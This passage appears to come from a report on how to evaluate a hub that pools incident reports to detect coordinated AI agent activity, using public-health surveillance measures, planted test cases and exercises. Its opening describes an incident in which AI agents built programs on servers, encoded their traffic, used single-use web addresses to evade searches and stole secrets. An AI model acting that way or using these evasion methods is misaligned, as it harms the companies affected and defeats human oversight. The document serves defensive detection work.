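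All the early evidence that anyone is known to have noticed was inside OpenAI. Without OpenAI's reports, the hub would have had nothing to match before Hugging Face filed a report. It would also have missed the small programs that agents built on Hugging Face's servers on May 26, unless Hugging Face had noticed them.

Hugging Face could have reported earlier, though this was unlikely. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, as noze reports, but nobody gave them high enough priority or combined them in time. Saturday, July 11, accounted for 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions. To make the link that weekend, both companies would have needed staff on duty who considered a single unexplained alert worth reporting.

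Text searches would have missed much of the evidence as well. The agents encoded their traffic and used more than a hundred web addresses only once each. A simple search of Hugging Face's logs recovered 25% of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest only after reproducing the agents' encoding. To match their evidence, companies would have had to rely on the few identifiers the agents kept using.

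### Measuring how well it works

*Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, CDC, 2001) sets out a standard method for judging disease surveillance. Five of its measures apply directly to a pooling body.

| Measure | Meaning | How a pooling body could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real events that the system detects | Plant test cases and count how many analysts find |
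| Predictive value | Share of alarms that turn out to be real | Divide confirmed cases by all investigated alarms |
| Timeliness | Time between one step and the next | Record when someone first saw, reported, matched and acted on each case |
| Representativeness | Whether reports reflect where events really happen | Compare reports with random checks of logs, including those of small organizations |
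| Acceptability | Willingness to take part | Track how many members report, how complete their forms are and how many leave |

Predictive value is often much lower than people expect. Suppose analysts review 1,000 clusters of reports a year, one of which is real coordination. They flag a real cluster 90% of the time and wrongly flag 1% of the others. Each year they raise about 10 false alarms (999 × 0.01) and catch an average of 0.9 real cases, so the predictive value is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 10), or about 8%.

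| Change to the system | Real cases caught a year | False alarms a year | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 10 | 8% |
| Recognize 99% of real clusters | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| Wrongly flag 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.90 | 1 | 47% |
| Add an independent check that passes 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones | 0.81 | 1 | 45% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few real cases, because nearly all clusters are harmless. Adding a second check, such as a query to the likely developer, achieves nearly as much as a tenfold improvement in the first check. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because analysts who dismissed every cluster would miss every real case and still be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the original system.

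A predictive value of 8% is acceptable if an alarm leads to a few phone calls, but not if it leads to a public accusation. Buehler and colleagues expected the predictive value of bioterrorism alarms to stay near zero as long as attacks were extremely rare. They thought health departments would have to weigh the false alarms against other benefits, such as finding natural outbreaks. Some of a pooling body's false alarms would likewise reveal faulty updates or leaked passwords that needed fixing.

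Few operators publish these figures. *Utility of emergency call centre, dispatch and ambulance data for syndromic surveillance* reviewed 12 published studies aimed at detecting outbreaks or unusual rises. Only two gave a sensitivity, specificity or predictive value. One of those two, from New York, found that selected types of emergency call had a sensitivity of 58% and a predictive value of 22% for flu-like illness.

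Evaluators learn the most about timeliness when they time each step separately. At OpenAI, about 14 days passed between the agents' first note and the first known sighting by staff, then another 40 before responders took the server offline. Faster detection alone would have removed only the shorter delay. Whether a delay matters depends on how quickly the harm spreads. In one study that German and colleagues cite, officials typically learned of a *Shigella* infection 11 days after symptoms began, and by then the patient's contacts could have infected others.

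Statistical alarms also take time. In *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*, the fastest individual method needed 41% of an outbreak's cases before it raised an alarm, and a majority vote among several methods needed 49%. For a short attack, a hub should ask members to save their logs without waiting for several tests to agree.

Reports are more representative when different kinds of observers can submit them. For example, pilots and airlines are among several groups who see aircraft hit birds. A study described in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* estimated that the FAA learned of 91% of wildlife collisions. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

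Asking for reports can work better than waiting for them. In 1983 Kentucky health officials sought out reports of hepatitis A, at a cost of about $4,300 in staff time and telephone calls. They found nine cases they would otherwise have missed, and by treating those patients' contacts they prevented an estimated seven more. A hub could telephone a rotating sample of small organizations to ask for reports. This may catch more cases without making reports arrive sooner, which is what another comparison of the two approaches found.

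### Tests that do not need a disaster

If real coordination occurs once a year, evaluators cannot learn much from real cases alone. If analysts caught nine of ten cases over ten years, their true sensitivity could still plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If evaluators planted 100 test cases and the analysts found 90, the range would narrow to 82–95%.

Planted cases should vary in difficulty. Some can share an exact string, some only part of one, and some only their timing. Others should look alike because of a shared cause other than coordination, to test whether analysts wrongly call them coordinated. Two people outside the analysis team should hold a sealed list of the planted cases, so they can stop a test before anyone pauses a real service or issues a warning.

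The test should also start inside the member organizations, where a real signal would first appear. With management's consent, evaluators can create an unexplained account with no permissions at several members and see who reports it. Suppose six organizations hold traces of one campaign. Each has a 50% chance of noticing and, if it notices, a 60% chance of reporting, so each has a 30% chance of sending a report. The hub needs at least two reports to make a match, and it has a 58% chance of receiving them. If analysts connect 90% of the matches they receive, the whole system catches only 52% of campaigns, whereas a test of the analysts alone would show 90%.

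Planted cases can also keep people alert. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that volunteers looking for a target among overlapping objects missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Partly for this reason, airport scanner software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images. But frequent planting makes analysts expect to find something, so their test scores may overstate how well they detect real cases, which are rare.

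Evaluators can also replay old cases. They should mix the records with others from ordinary weeks and release them in their original order to analysts who do not know the outcome. Buehler and colleagues likewise recommend using both simulated outbreaks and historical data. The replay of OpenAI's case above is a weaker test because the design already accounts for what went wrong. Cases that did not shape the design, and cases that proved harmless, would be more informative.

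Joint exercises test whether people answer the telephone, understand the request and have the authority to act. Results from other fields suggest that the first attempt will go badly in places:

- In 2022 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, broke into a large infrastructure organization's network at its own request. The testers then took 13 actions designed to provoke a response. The organization had mature defenses but detected none of the testers' activity.
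- In 2015 and 2016 New York City sent people posing as patients with measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease, to 49 emergency rooms. Staff masked and isolated them in 78% of 95 drills. They did much better when they asked about recent travel, which suggests that a routine question on a form can matter more than general vigilance.
- In 2019 US federal agencies and 12 states rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge. COVID-19 arrived within months, before the government had resolved many of the problems the exercise had found.

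An exercise for a pooling body should include a pause request on a weekend night, an operator who refuses it, and a false lead that points to an innocent company. Each failure needs a named person to fix it and a date for repeating the test.

### Questions for judging a proposed scheme

- Can someone report an oddity without showing harm, knowing the motive or naming the model?
- Will the report contain exact names and times, and will the sender's logs still exist when an analyst asks for them?
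- Can the scheme connect reports from separate teams inside one developer?
- How many organizations checked their systems and found nothing?
- What share of planted cases did the whole system find last year, how quickly, and with how many false alarms?
- Who can request a pause at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and what happens if the operator says no?
- Can anyone who funds the scheme, or punishes companies, see who reported what?
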